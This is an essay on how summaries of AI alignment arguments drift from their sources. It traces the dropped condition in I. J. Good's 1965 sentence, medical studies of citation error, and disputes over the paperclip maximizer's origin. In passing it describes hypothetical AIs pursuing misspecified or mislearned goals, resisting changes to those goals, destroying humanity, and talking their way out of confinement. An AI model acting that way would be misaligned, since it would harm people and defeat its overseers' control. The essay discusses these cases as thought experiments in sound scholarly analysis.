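# How summaries of AI alignment positions drift from their sources

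## What drift is, and why alignment writing is prone to it

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend. Writers have argued about it since long before such systems existed, and many of the arguments now reach readers second-hand, through book chapters, news stories, forum posts and chatbot answers. A summary has to leave things out, and sometimes the writer leaves out part of the claim itself. Later writers copy the shorter version, and after some years people mistake it for the original author's view, as happened with one of the oldest sentences in the field.

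### Good's sentence and its missing half

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

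Many readers have seen only the first half of that sentence. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used the passage as an epigraph in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), with a full stop after "make". The philosopher David Chalmers made the same cut on the first page of *The Singularity* (2010), as did Uziel Awret in an *Introduction* to the singularity debate. The quotation also stops there in *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, on the reference site History of Information, and at the head of *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. None of the five marks the cut with an ellipsis.

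Good's full sentence is conditional. It says that people need invent nothing more if the machine is docile in this particular way. It makes no claim about a machine that is not docile. In that case people would still need some means of control, so the machine would not be their last necessary invention. Ending the sentence at "make" turns it into an unconditional forecast that covers docile and disobedient machines alike. The cut also removes an oddity in Good's version, where the instructions for control come from the machine, so the machine must be docile before people have them.

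Good also left out the condition himself. In the conclusions of the same paper, he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century and that "it will be the last invention that man need make". The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted both passages one after the other (Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*), so readers of that essay can see both versions. A summary based only on the conclusions could fairly have made the unconditional claim, but the five shortened quotations come from the earlier passage, where the sentence ends with the condition.

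These writers do acknowledge the danger. Kurzweil's book has a section on protection from "unfriendly" AI, Chalmers lists "an end to the human race" among the possible outcomes, and Aschenbrenner mentions the "peril" of superintelligence a few lines above the quotation. But their readers don't learn that Good had made the risk part of the argument in 1965.

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat complained that people almost always leave out the condition and the paper's opening line, where Good wrote that human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine. "Almost always" is Barrat's impression, not a count. Vinge kept the condition, and so did the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) reproduced on the reading site Bookmate.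 Barrat's pairing is still useful because the opening line is more enthusiastic than the famous passage, while the condition is more wary. Good also put an enormous value on the machine and remarked that "the sign is uncertain". In the full paper, he thought the machine necessary but did not take its good behaviour for granted.

### The forms of drift

A source text is the dated document in which someone first stated a position, as it read on that date. Drift is a change in what people think a position claims while its source text stays the same. It comes in several forms, and a single summary can contain more than one.

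- A lost qualification is a condition, hedge or denominator that is in the source text and missing from the summary. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 "more probable than not"; in Chalmers's list of forecasts, Good simply "predicts" one by that year.
- Merged claims are claims that the source keeps apart and the summary runs together. Chalmers treats the intelligence explosion as logically independent of a "speed explosion", in which faster computers shorten each round of design. A writer who credits Good with both, under the name "singularity", has merged them.
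- A straw man is a version of an opponent's argument that is weaker than the one the opponent gave. A critic who faulted Good for assuming that the machine would obey would be answering the shortened sentence.
- A changed attribution moves a claim to another person, text or date. History of Information credits the 1965 paper with originating the idea. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments (Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*) places it in 1959, and Good's own paragraph cites a report he wrote that year.
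- A retroactive reinterpretation is a later statement, by the author or anyone else, that an old text meant something its wording does not clearly say. Barrat takes the condition to show that Good did not believe people would know how to control the machine unless it told them. The wording allows that reading without requiring it.

A summary can disagree harshly with its source without drifting from it. Vinge quoted Good's condition and then rejected the hope behind it, arguing that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge also complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". The complaint is fair, because Good gave only part of one sentence to the possibility that the human race "will become redundant" before moving on to other ethical problems.

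A writer who openly revises his own earlier claim is not causing drift either. Good did this in 1998, in a biographical note he wrote in the third person for an award from a computing society. According to Barrat, Good quoted the opening line of his 1965 paper there and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", since international competition would keep people from stopping the machines. It would be drift if someone then described the 1965 paper as a prophecy of extinction, or presented its opening line as Good's final view.

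Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant for many years, remembered that Good had changed his mind, but some days passed before she recalled the occasion and produced the note. Until then, Barrat had only her recollection to rely on. Later testimony, meaning what a person says now about what they believed or meant then, also needs to be checked against a document. It is evidence, but the speaker may have picked up new views in the years between.

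### Concepts, people and forums

Good's "ultraintelligent machine" is an early name for what writers now call a superintelligence, though they differ on how capable such a system must be. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), an introductory article for the Future of Life Institute, describes artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system about as capable as a human across a wide range of domains, and a superintelligence as one that far surpasses human cognitive abilities. Chalmers sets a higher threshold for superintelligence, requiring a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A summary that swaps "AGI" and "superintelligence" therefore changes which kind of machine is being forecast.

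A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. To choose between actions, the agent works out the expected utility of each one. For an action *a*, it multiplies the utility *U* of every outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

It then takes the action with the highest total. In 1965, Good called this rule the "principle of rationality" and noted that a real reasoner must also account for the time and effort that thinking takes. The formula doesn't guarantee that the numbers match what people want.

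In an outer alignment failure, an AI pursues the goal its makers gave it, but that goal is wrong. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a scenario that a sceptic might raise, in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in mathematics, and the AI turns the solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. The AI does what it was literally asked to do, but the request left out nearly everything people care about.

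In an inner alignment failure, an AI ends up with a goal different from the one its training was meant to give it. Suppose trainers reward a robot for reaching the exit of a maze, and every exit in the training mazes happens to be green. The robot may learn to seek green things instead of exits, even though the trainers rewarded the right behaviour. People now apply the term "inner alignment" to many texts written before the term was coined.

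Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher, has argued since the early 2000s that machines smarter than people could be catastrophic. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Nate Soares also works. According to MIRI's history page, the institute was founded to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, but between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky realised that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem, and MIRI turned most of its research to it. MIRI now calls for a halt to AI development until someone has solved that problem.

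That is an organisation reporting its own change of mind. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy's page about one of its grants to MIRI gives a different founding mission, to "help humanity prepare" for a coming moment in the development of machines. A group could hold both aims at once, but they leave very different impressions of what the founders wanted. The institute's own documents from 2000 are better evidence of that than either later page.

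Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who kept Good's condition, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford until it closed in 2024. Many people who haven't read his book *Superintelligence* know its arguments from guides such as the online *Superintelligence FAQ*. The FAQ's introduction describes its explanations as "loosely adapted" from the book.

Much of the discussion takes place on two websites. LessWrong, which Yudkowsky helped start in 2009, is a forum and group blog about reasoning and AI. The EA Forum serves the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. On both sites people post essays, vote on them and argue in the comments, and authors can revise a post after publishing it.

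### How wording gets lost

Good wrote that people often remember for a long time what an exposition meant, but "seldom how it was worded", and he thought the reason was efficiency. If a brain stored each proposition separately in a hundred different wordings, every link between two propositions would require 100 × 100, or 10,000, links between wordings. Storing each meaning once requires far fewer links.

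He called the process "regeneration". A listener hears a blurred sound, decides which known word it was, and keeps the word instead of the sound. Each all-or-nothing decision loses information. Good believed that something similar happens with whole sentences and with meanings. He did not apply the idea to summaries of arguments, but it fits them well. A reader who expects boundless optimism from a 1960s futurist will read Good's sentence that way and can easily lose a clause beginning "provided that".

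Drift can happen in any subject, and researchers have measured citation error rates in several. The usual remedy is to go back to a fixed, dated text, but alignment has fewer of those than most academic fields.

Chalmers observed in 2010 that Good's article was "largely unappreciated at the time" and that later discussion took place mostly outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books and media, and at workshops organised by the Singularity Institute. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, on the reference site Timelines, records how some of these texts were published. On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky posted version 1.0 of "The Plan to Singularity" to three mailing lists. In February another list, SL4, opened for discussion of superintelligent AI and existential risks. Version 2.0a of "Coding a Transhuman AI" appeared in May, "rushed out" in time for a conference.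 If a critic cites a text like these without a version number, readers may not be able to tell which wording the critic read.

*Creating Friendly AI* went through several 0.9 versions before its formal launch on 15 June 2001. A copy now in circulation has MIRI's present name on the cover, a contact address at MIRI's present website, and links to 2011 web archive snapshots of old pages. The argument may well be word for word as Yudkowsky launched it, but someone has clearly edited the file since, so we can't assume that the date on the title page applies to every line.

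Summaries can also present a withdrawn claim as current. In a 1996 web article, Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021. By 2010, the article was labeled "obsolete". Chalmers cited the prediction in his main text and noted in a footnote that Yudkowsky no longer endorsed it. Chalmers was careful, but anyone who copies his sentence without the footnote leaves out the retraction.

Sometimes a text survives because an outsider saved it. Open Philanthropy's website hosts a 2016 printout of Muehlhauser's timeline, originally a LessWrong post, which includes fragments of other posts from the forum's sidebar that day. Good's paper appeared in an academic series, but even it circulates online in a retyped copy that still contains the typist's queries. In the paper, Good states the chance of success that would justify the machine's cost, given its value. The copy gives this probability as "about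 108", followed by a note to check the superscript. Good had put the value at a billion times the likely budget, so he presumably wrote 10⁻⁸.

The technology has changed as well. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a vast artificial neural network that people would teach like a child, by reward and punishment. In 2001 Yudkowsky set out the "design features and cognitive architecture" of a benevolent AI and wrote at length about goal systems that programmers would build. Today's language models learn from enormous quantities of text, and developers then shape their behaviour with further training rather than writing out their goals as a component.

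Aschenbrenner's chapter opens with Good's words about a machine that designs better machines. It then forecasts perhaps a hundred million copies of an automated AI researcher, running experiments on a limited supply of computing power and making a decade of progress in a year or less. The forecast builds on Good's idea, but Good never proposed this mechanism or these numbers. Readers can also bring newer ideas to an old text without noticing. Someone who reads the word "goal" in an essay from 2001 is likely to picture a language model, and may then praise or blame the author for a claim about language models. It is reasonable to ask whether the old argument applies to the new systems, but the answer doesn't show what the author was claiming in 2001.

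## How often citations misstate their sources

Five writers cut the condition from Good's sentence, but five examples can't show how common such errors are. Medical researchers have measured this in their own field since the 1980s by checking large sets of citations against their sources and counting the mismatches. One of them, the neurologist Steven Greenberg, also traced a single claim through all the papers he could find that discussed it. He described several kinds of citation distortion, in which the way a claim is cited makes it look better supported than its evidence warrants.

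### One claim in 242 papers

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) examined a belief about sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The belief was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known for injuring the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had presented this as likely or as established fact, and the belief was shaping research and treatment trials.

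Greenberg searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for English-language articles that might mention beta amyloid or its precursors together with muscle disease. Of the 766 papers he found, 242 discussed these molecules in inclusion body myositis. He collected every statement and citation these papers made about the claim, and marked each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. He also noted which papers contained primary experimental data on the claim and which were reviews, animal or cell experiments, or something else. A colleague checked the extracted text for 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data.

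The finished network had 242 papers and 675 citations, of which 636 were supportive, 18 neutral and 21 critical. It also had 220,553 citation paths supporting the claim. A citation path is a chain of citations leading from one paper to another, and even a small network can have a surprising number of them. Suppose there are six papers:

- Paper A reports an experiment that supports a claim.
- Paper B reports an experiment that counts against it.
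- Paper C, a review, cites A.
- Paper D, another review, cites A and C.
- Paper E, a third review, cites A, C and D.
- Paper F, a fourth, cites A, C, D and E.

Reviews C, D, E and F each cite A and every earlier review, and nobody cites B. C has one citation path to A, D has two (one direct and one through C), E has four, and F has eight. That makes ten citations and fifteen paths to A, all resting on one experiment. A fifth review that cited A and all four earlier reviews would add sixteen more paths but no new evidence. Someone who looks up F's references will find four papers that agree with each other, and may not notice that only one of them contains an experiment.

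Greenberg sorted the distortions in the real network into three types. One of them, citation bias, is the systematic neglect of papers whose content conflicts with a claim. Four papers from one laboratory reported data supporting the amyloid claim, and two of the four probably described mostly the same data. Six other papers contained data that weakened or refuted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. Three of the neglected papers came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands. Two more of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so hostility towards rival researchers can't explain the pattern.

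Amplification occurs when citations to papers that have no data on a claim increase its apparent support, as with the reviews in the toy network. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations to the amyloid claim grew sevenfold and the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold. Four review papers by a single research group carried 95% of the paths, compared with 8% for four papers picked at random.

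Invention covers several ways of creating a fact through citation. One paper had suggested that deposits of beta amyloid "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it but dropped the qualification, stating that the deposits come before other damage to the muscle. Greenberg called this citation transmutation. Papers cited one another 37 times on this question of timing, and nine of those citations led to papers that contained nothing about it.

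He counted citation diversion, in which a writer cites a paper but changes its meaning, as another form of invention. One study found neither beta amyloid nor its precursor protein in three of five patients, and found them in only a "few fibres" in the other two. Three later papers cited it as having "confirmed" the claim. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

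The same habits appeared in grant proposals. Greenberg asked the US National Institutes of Health for 27 funded proposals that mentioned the claim and received nine, which seemed to be the most relevant. Eight of the nine contained citation bias or invention.

Greenberg tested how much the neglect of critical papers mattered by simulating a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time. In this simulation, five of the six neglected papers ranked as authorities under the kind of calculation search engines use to find important web pages. Similarly, B in the toy network would have fifteen paths if all four reviews had cited it.

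Greenberg did not test the amyloid claim experimentally. Six years later, Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues (2015), in *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis*, argued that inflammation comes first. Greenberg also had to interpret what each paper meant, and he conceded that whether a "few fibres" confirm the claim is perhaps open to interpretation. The pattern doesn't prove bad faith either, because no review article mentioned the critical data and many authors may not have known about it.

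*Distortions in Scientific Literature* (Dong, Huang and Zhou, 2018) repeated Greenberg's analysis on the same network, looking for the same three distortions. This checks Greenberg's method but can't show whether other claims spread in the same way. *Citation bias* (Gøtzsche, 2021) reviews the larger body of evidence on citation bias. In 2017, a Dutch group pooled 52 studies from across the sciences and found that articles with a positive conclusion supporting the investigators' view received about 2.7 times as many citations as others. The group later built a network of 108 articles on trans fats and cholesterol, and judged that articles suggesting harm had received disproportionate attention. But in reviews of pneumococcal vaccines, trials that did not support the vaccine were twice as likely to be cited, perhaps because they were more recent.

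### The error rate in medicine

Greenberg's percentages cover only one claim. The best source on how often medical citations in general misstate their sources is *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), which pooled 46 studies that checked citations against their sources. It updates an earlier analysis, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). In this literature, a "quotation" is any statement that a writer supports with a source, usually in paraphrase.

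| | 2015 analysis | 2025 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies pooled | 28 | 46 |
| Items checked | 7,321 references | 32,074 quotations |
| Wrong in any way | 25.4% | 16.9% |
| Seriously wrong | 11.9% | 8.0% |
| Trend over time | None found | None found |

The rate is lower in 2025 because the method changed, not because citations became more accurate. Many of the older studies counted errors per reference, and an article often uses the same reference more than once. If researchers find 25 errors in 100 references, the rate is 25% per reference, but if the articles use those references 156 times, the rate is 16% per use. For the 2025 analysis, Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of uses wherever a study had not reported it. When they applied this method to the 28 older studies, the rate was 17.0%, almost the same as the new figure. The quotations they covered date from 1984 to 2022, and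 accuracy neither improved nor declined over that time.

Roughly half the errors were major, which usually means the source does not support the claim at all. In one example from 1985, an article made a firm statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. Minor errors are slips such as writing "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total also includes secondary quotations, where a writer cites a review instead of the original study, which made up 5.3% of quotations in the studies that counted them.

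By the 2025 estimate, a new study of the same kind could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Some of that variation comes from the judgement of the people checking. Researchers measure their agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Seven of the medical studies reported it, with an average of 0.73. But an abstract for the Peer Review Congress reports only 0.31 for raters deciding whether citations in a public dataset were accurate. "About one in six" is therefore a reasonable summary for medicine, but a more precise figure would be unreliable.

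The figure may already have drifted from its source. Holden Thorp, accepting an award for health communications, said that 17% of citations "in the general literature" misrepresent the findings of the cited paper. Jodi Schneider, who serves with Thorp on a National Academy of Sciences study of corrections and retractions, quoted the remark online and linked to the 2025 meta-analysis. If that was Thorp's source, he left out that the meta-analysis covers only medicine and that its total includes minor errors and secondary quotations as well as misrepresented findings.

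### The five-sentence letter

In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had examined the files of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it. They concluded that, despite widespread use of narcotics in hospitals, addiction was rare in medical patients without such a history.

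*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) found 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017. Eleven other letters that the journal published around the same time had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers independently assessed how each citing article portrayed the 1980 letter. Of the 608 articles, 439 (72.2%) used it to support the claim that patients given opioids seldom became addicted, and 491 (80.8%) did not say that the patients in the letter had been in hospital.

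The second number is the better measure of drift. Porter and Jick concluded that addiction was rare, so many of the 439 articles got the letter's main point right but left out the setting. The omission mattered because doctors were deciding whether to prescribe opioids for months or years to people with chronic pain at home, and the letter had no data on such patients. Some writers went much further. According to CBS News, one wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

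Jick told the Associated Press in 2017 that the letter referred only to people who received opioids in hospital for a short period. In the original letter, Porter and Jick did specify hospital patients, but they did not say how long anyone took the drugs.

Even reports about the misquotation misstated their sources. The CBS News story opens by saying that nearly 40,000 patients were given powerful pain drugs, but that is the number of patients monitored, more than three times the number who received a narcotic. Rutgers' *The Four-Sentence Letter Behind the Rise of Oxycontin* omits one of the letter's sentences and two of its four cases of addiction. Leung and colleagues wrote that they believed the pattern of citation had "contributed" to the opioid crisis by helping to shape a reassuring story. WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets That It Fed The Opioid Crisis* attributes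 to their article the claim that inaccurate accounts of the letter "led to a dramatic increase" in prescribing.

Researchers disagree about how much damage the letter did. David Juurlink, who led the 2017 analysis, told reporters that its role was difficult to overstate. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, thought the letter was unlikely to have had a profound effect on its own, and treated it as a symbol of how drug companies and others influenced doctors. Citation counts can't settle the question, because they don't show what persuaded doctors to prescribe.

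The 80.8% is not a base rate either, because people tend to audit a single paper's citations after noticing that something is wrong with them. Baethge and Jergas left such audits out of their average for that reason. The results also vary widely. Jergas and Baethge describe one audit that found major errors in 53 of 150 references to a hand surgery article, and another that found errors of any kind in only 14 of 121 references to an article on primary care.

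### Machine learning and AI safety

There seems to be no measured rate of misquotation for machine learning papers or AI safety writing. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 1,453 citations, about two thirds of which misstate their source, but that proportion doesn't measure how often errors occur in published work. Natural errors take a lot of time to collect, so researchers made the wrong citations by distorting correct ones. Liu and colleagues did find published examples of eight kinds of error, including over-generalisation, so these errors do occur in the literature.

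*To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to count objective mistakes per paper at leading AI venues, not the share of citations that misstate a source. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) found references to works that do not exist in up to 6% of papers at some conferences, but that figure does not cover real references that fail to support the sentences they follow.

Automated counts can also be badly wrong. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced, but this result did not hold up on re-examination. The software had been reading references from PDF files, where a lost space can make a genuine identifier look invented and a fragment of a table can look like a reference to a missing work.

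The closest thing to a count in AI safety comes from a wiki that uses software to check its own records. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* gives an accuracy rate of 98%, but also lists 74% of its 10,239 records as "verified correct". Both figures use the same 7,562 confirmed records, but the 98% rate excludes every record the software could not verify and most of those it flagged as having issues. The records on display are also simple facts, such as which person belongs to which organisation, and are much easier to check than a summary of someone's argument.

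### From medical papers to forum debates

The medical error rate can't be assumed to apply to alignment, but some of the causes probably do. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, compared about 13 million pairs of sentences from many fields. Each pair contained a citing sentence and the closest matching claim in the cited paper, and a model scored how well they matched from 1 to 5. They matched more closely when the source was recent, free to read and from the same field as the citing paper.

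Alignment has one of these advantages, since most of its texts are free online. But many of its disputes are about essays that are ten or twenty years old, and the people citing them may be philosophers, economists or journalists.

Chen and colleagues also found what they call a telephone effect. They matched papers that cited only an original source with papers that also cited an intermediary that had cited that source. The second group scored 0.06 lower on a five-point scale. This difference is small, and they warn that their score does not directly measure miscitation. Its direction still fits Greenberg's account, as does their finding that a less faithful intermediary went with a less faithful later citation.

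Some people never consult the original, though it is hard to say how many. Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury estimated from the spread of misprints that scientists copy 70–90% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes a citation-checking tool, reports that they "found" this and adds that the scientists copied without reading the original, although a scientist can read a paper and still copy its reference from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues present the figure more cautiously, as an estimate from a model of bibliographies in physics. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern keeps a list of claims that became more believable as people repeated them, and also blames writers who don't read what they cite.

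Medical papers have numbered references, so a researcher can draw a random sample and work out an error rate. But someone on a forum may write that "MIRI thinks" something without linking to any text, leaving no citation to check. Even in medicine, according to Baethge and Jergas, none of the studies counted places where a needed citation was missing. A forum error rate that covered only links would miss many of the claims most likely to have drifted from their sources.

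An author can reply to a bad summary on a forum within hours, whereas the *New England Journal of Medicine* took 37 years to attach a warning to the opioid letter. Later writers may still copy the summary without reading the comments, and no one seems to have measured how often they do.

Greenberg's idea of amplification also needs some adjustment, because a forum post with no experiments can contain a new and valid argument about AI, while a medical review with no experiments adds no evidence about a disease. The comparison works better when the question is what somebody claimed, since the source text then takes the place of the experiment. Twenty posts that describe Yudkowsky's view and link to one another supply no more evidence of what he wrote than the one post whose author checked the original.

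The grading of errors is harder to apply to summaries of alignment positions. In *Understanding before verifying*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three experts check 1,444 citations in information science. They classed a claim that goes further than its source as a minor error if the source clearly supports at least part of it. By that standard, the shortened version of Good's sentence would probably be a minor error, because Good did write that the machine would be the last invention people need make. But the missing words matter most in an argument about whether Good took the machine's obedience for granted.

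## The paperclip maximizer: who said it first and what it was meant to show

The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. If it were intelligent enough, it would turn the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips, without any hostility towards people. In the version most people know, someone tells an AI to make paperclips, or puts it in charge of a paperclip factory, and it keeps carrying out the order long after anyone would want it to stop.

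Yudkowsky has said since 2018 that he meant a case where the builders wanted a different goal altogether and failed to get it into the machine, which ended up with the goal of making an object nobody had chosen. In the version where the machine follows a bad instruction, which is an outer alignment failure, a better instruction might have kept people safe. Better wording won't help if builders can't reliably make an AI adopt any goal, which is closer to an inner alignment failure.

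People who argue about the paperclip maximizer don't agree on which text is the original, so a summary of it is harder to check than a citation of the opioid letter, whose five sentences anyone could look up.

### The texts of 2003

The earliest known mention is in a message that Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology. Someone in the discussion had apparently credited hostile AIs with attractive qualities. Yudkowsky replied that he would be less disturbed if he expected them to have any of those qualities besides "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this goal seems stupid to people only because they judge it with their "full moral architectures". He didn't present the paperclips as a new idea or explain how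 an AI might come to have that goal.

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) uses the example twice. The first is in a list of ways superintelligence differs from other technologies. Under the heading "Artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives", Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could have a sole goal that was "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and that it would resist any attempt to change that goal. This passage is about which kinds of mind are possible, and it doesn't mention designers or explain where the goal came from.

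Later in the paper, Bostrom considered how developers might fail to build a philanthropic superintelligence. They might deliberately build one that served only a small group, or "a well-meaning team of programmers" might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system". Such a mistake could produce a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into "paperclip manufacturing facilities".

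The popular version keeps only this second use, in which people make a mistake, and adds a request for paperclips that appears in neither passage. The well-meaning programmers presumably wanted something benevolent. Bostrom didn't say what their mistake was, so readers can imagine either a badly chosen goal or a good goal badly implemented.

He ended the paragraph by advising care about what we wish for from a superintelligence, "because we might get it". But the sentence before it describes a different failure from the paperclips, a "false utopia" that looks desirable at first but turns out to have lost something essential. A hurried reader could easily think the warning about wishes refers to the paperclips, and would then come away with most of the popular story.

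It is hard to tell which of the two authors' texts came first. Bostrom's website gives the year and page numbers of the printed paper but no month, and he must have written it some time before it came out. The site also calls its text a "slightly revised version" of the printed one. Both paperclip passages have the same wording on the website as in a PDF copy that still contains an error corrected on the website ("perseveres memory" for "preserves memory"), so the revisions probably didn't change them.

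The March message is therefore the earliest use with a firm date, but Bostrom may already have written his paper by then. In it he cited Yudkowsky for an experiment on whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement and for *Creating Friendly AI*, but he credited nobody with the paperclips. Perhaps he thought the example was his own, or that a passing illustration didn't need a credit.

The idea behind the example is older than either text, and Bostrom saw the problem before Yudkowsky did, even if Yudkowsky was the first to say "paperclips". In an exchange in December 1998, Bostrom told Yudkowsky that he was not at all certain a superintelligent machine would be moral, and that its builders should give it strong moral drives. Yudkowsky wanted them to program it to seek correct answers instead. When Bostrom warned that machines built in the wrong way might not be moral, Yudkowsky answered,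 "I hope not." By March 2003, Yudkowsky had accepted that a very intelligent machine could have a worthless goal.

### Yudkowsky's later account

In February 2018 the podcaster Sam Harris asked Yudkowsky whether the paperclip thought experiment came from Bostrom. "As far as I know, it's me," Yudkowsky answered, according to the transcript in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), but he added, "It could still be Bostrom." He said someone had searched a mailing list's archives and that, if the idea began on that list, he was the first there to use the word "paperclips".

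As Yudkowsky remembered the original discussion, somebody had argued that people shouldn't stand in the way of machines smarter than themselves, because whatever those machines created would be worthwhile. He replied that an AI might end up with "a randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happened to be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. He thought retelling had "a little bit distorted" this into the story of the paperclip factory. He objected that the first general AI would come from a research lab and that nobody there would be "dumb enough" to tell it to make paperclips. He was worried about the technical difficulty of giving an AI a particular goal and making it keep that goal.

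A maximizer would make molecular paperclips rather than steel ones if its utility function counted every paperclip-shaped object equally, whatever its size. A steel paperclip weighs about a gram. If a molecular one weighed 10⁻¹⁷ grams, the same gram of matter would yield 10¹⁷ of them. This holds wherever the goal came from, so an AI that someone had ordered to make paperclips would also shrink them unless its goal ruled that out. A reader therefore can't infer from the size of the paperclips whether the builders chose the wrong goal or failed to instil the right one.

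Yudkowsky repeated the account on Twitter in late 2018, describing an "utter alignment failure" that left an AI with a seemingly random utility function. In October 2022, in a thread that touched on inner alignment, he called the lesson of the popular version "false and not valuable". In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find his original message, which he thought he had probably sent to Extropians or to SL4, the list for discussing superintelligent AI. He said it was where he first talked about losing control of an AI's utility function and ending up with tiny paperclip-shaped molecules. The March 2003 message doesn't fit that description, and it appears that no one has found one that does.

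He has also used the example to make points unrelated to how an AI gets its goal. In the same 2018 interview, he used it to defend the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI of any level of intelligence could pursue almost any goal. He imagines a being from another dimension offering humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip people make. People could work out how to make enormous numbers of paperclips, and they would remember to grow food, do research and defend themselves because these would help them make more. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason in the same way, so its odd goal wouldn't make it any less capable.

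Yudkowsky used the example in a challenge to an economist, quoted by Caplan (2016), to show that an AI could harm people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it could turn into paperclips. *Paperclip maximizer*, an undated wiki entry he wrote with others, gives the machine a precise utility function, which rises in proportion to the number of paperclips and to how many seconds each one lasts. Ten paperclips that last 100 seconds count for as much as one that lasts 1,000. The entry doesn't mention molecules or squiggles. It also doesn't explain how the machine came to want paperclips, which makes no difference to these arguments.

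### How the wiki entry changed

Raymond Arnold changed the LessWrong wiki's account of the example's origin in two successive edits. The older text, LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, credits Bostrom, as does *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a copy on another website. The revision history is in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* on the Alignment Forum, a sister site that shares the wiki. It lists the editors but not the dates of their changes.

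| Version | Who gets the credit | What the AI maximises | The intended lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older text, still in the 2022 copy | "First described by Bostrom (2003)" | Paperclips | Human values are contingent, and a powerful AI need not share them |
| Arnold's first edit | "conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom (circa 2003)" | Molecular squiggles | "The originally intended lesson was of inner alignment failure" |
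| Arnold's second edit | "mentioned by Yudkowsky on the extropian's mailing list" | Molecular squiggles | "Yudkowsky has since stated" that this was the lesson |

Arnold had made both edits by 5 April 2023, when Ryan Greenblatt made the next change, according to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*. If the 2022 label on the copy is right, Arnold made them no earlier than 2022, within months of Yudkowsky's $200 offer.

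Arnold's first edit presented a claim about what someone had meant as a fact about the example. The second corrected this by attributing the claim to Yudkowsky and marking it as a later statement, as an encyclopedia should do with later testimony.

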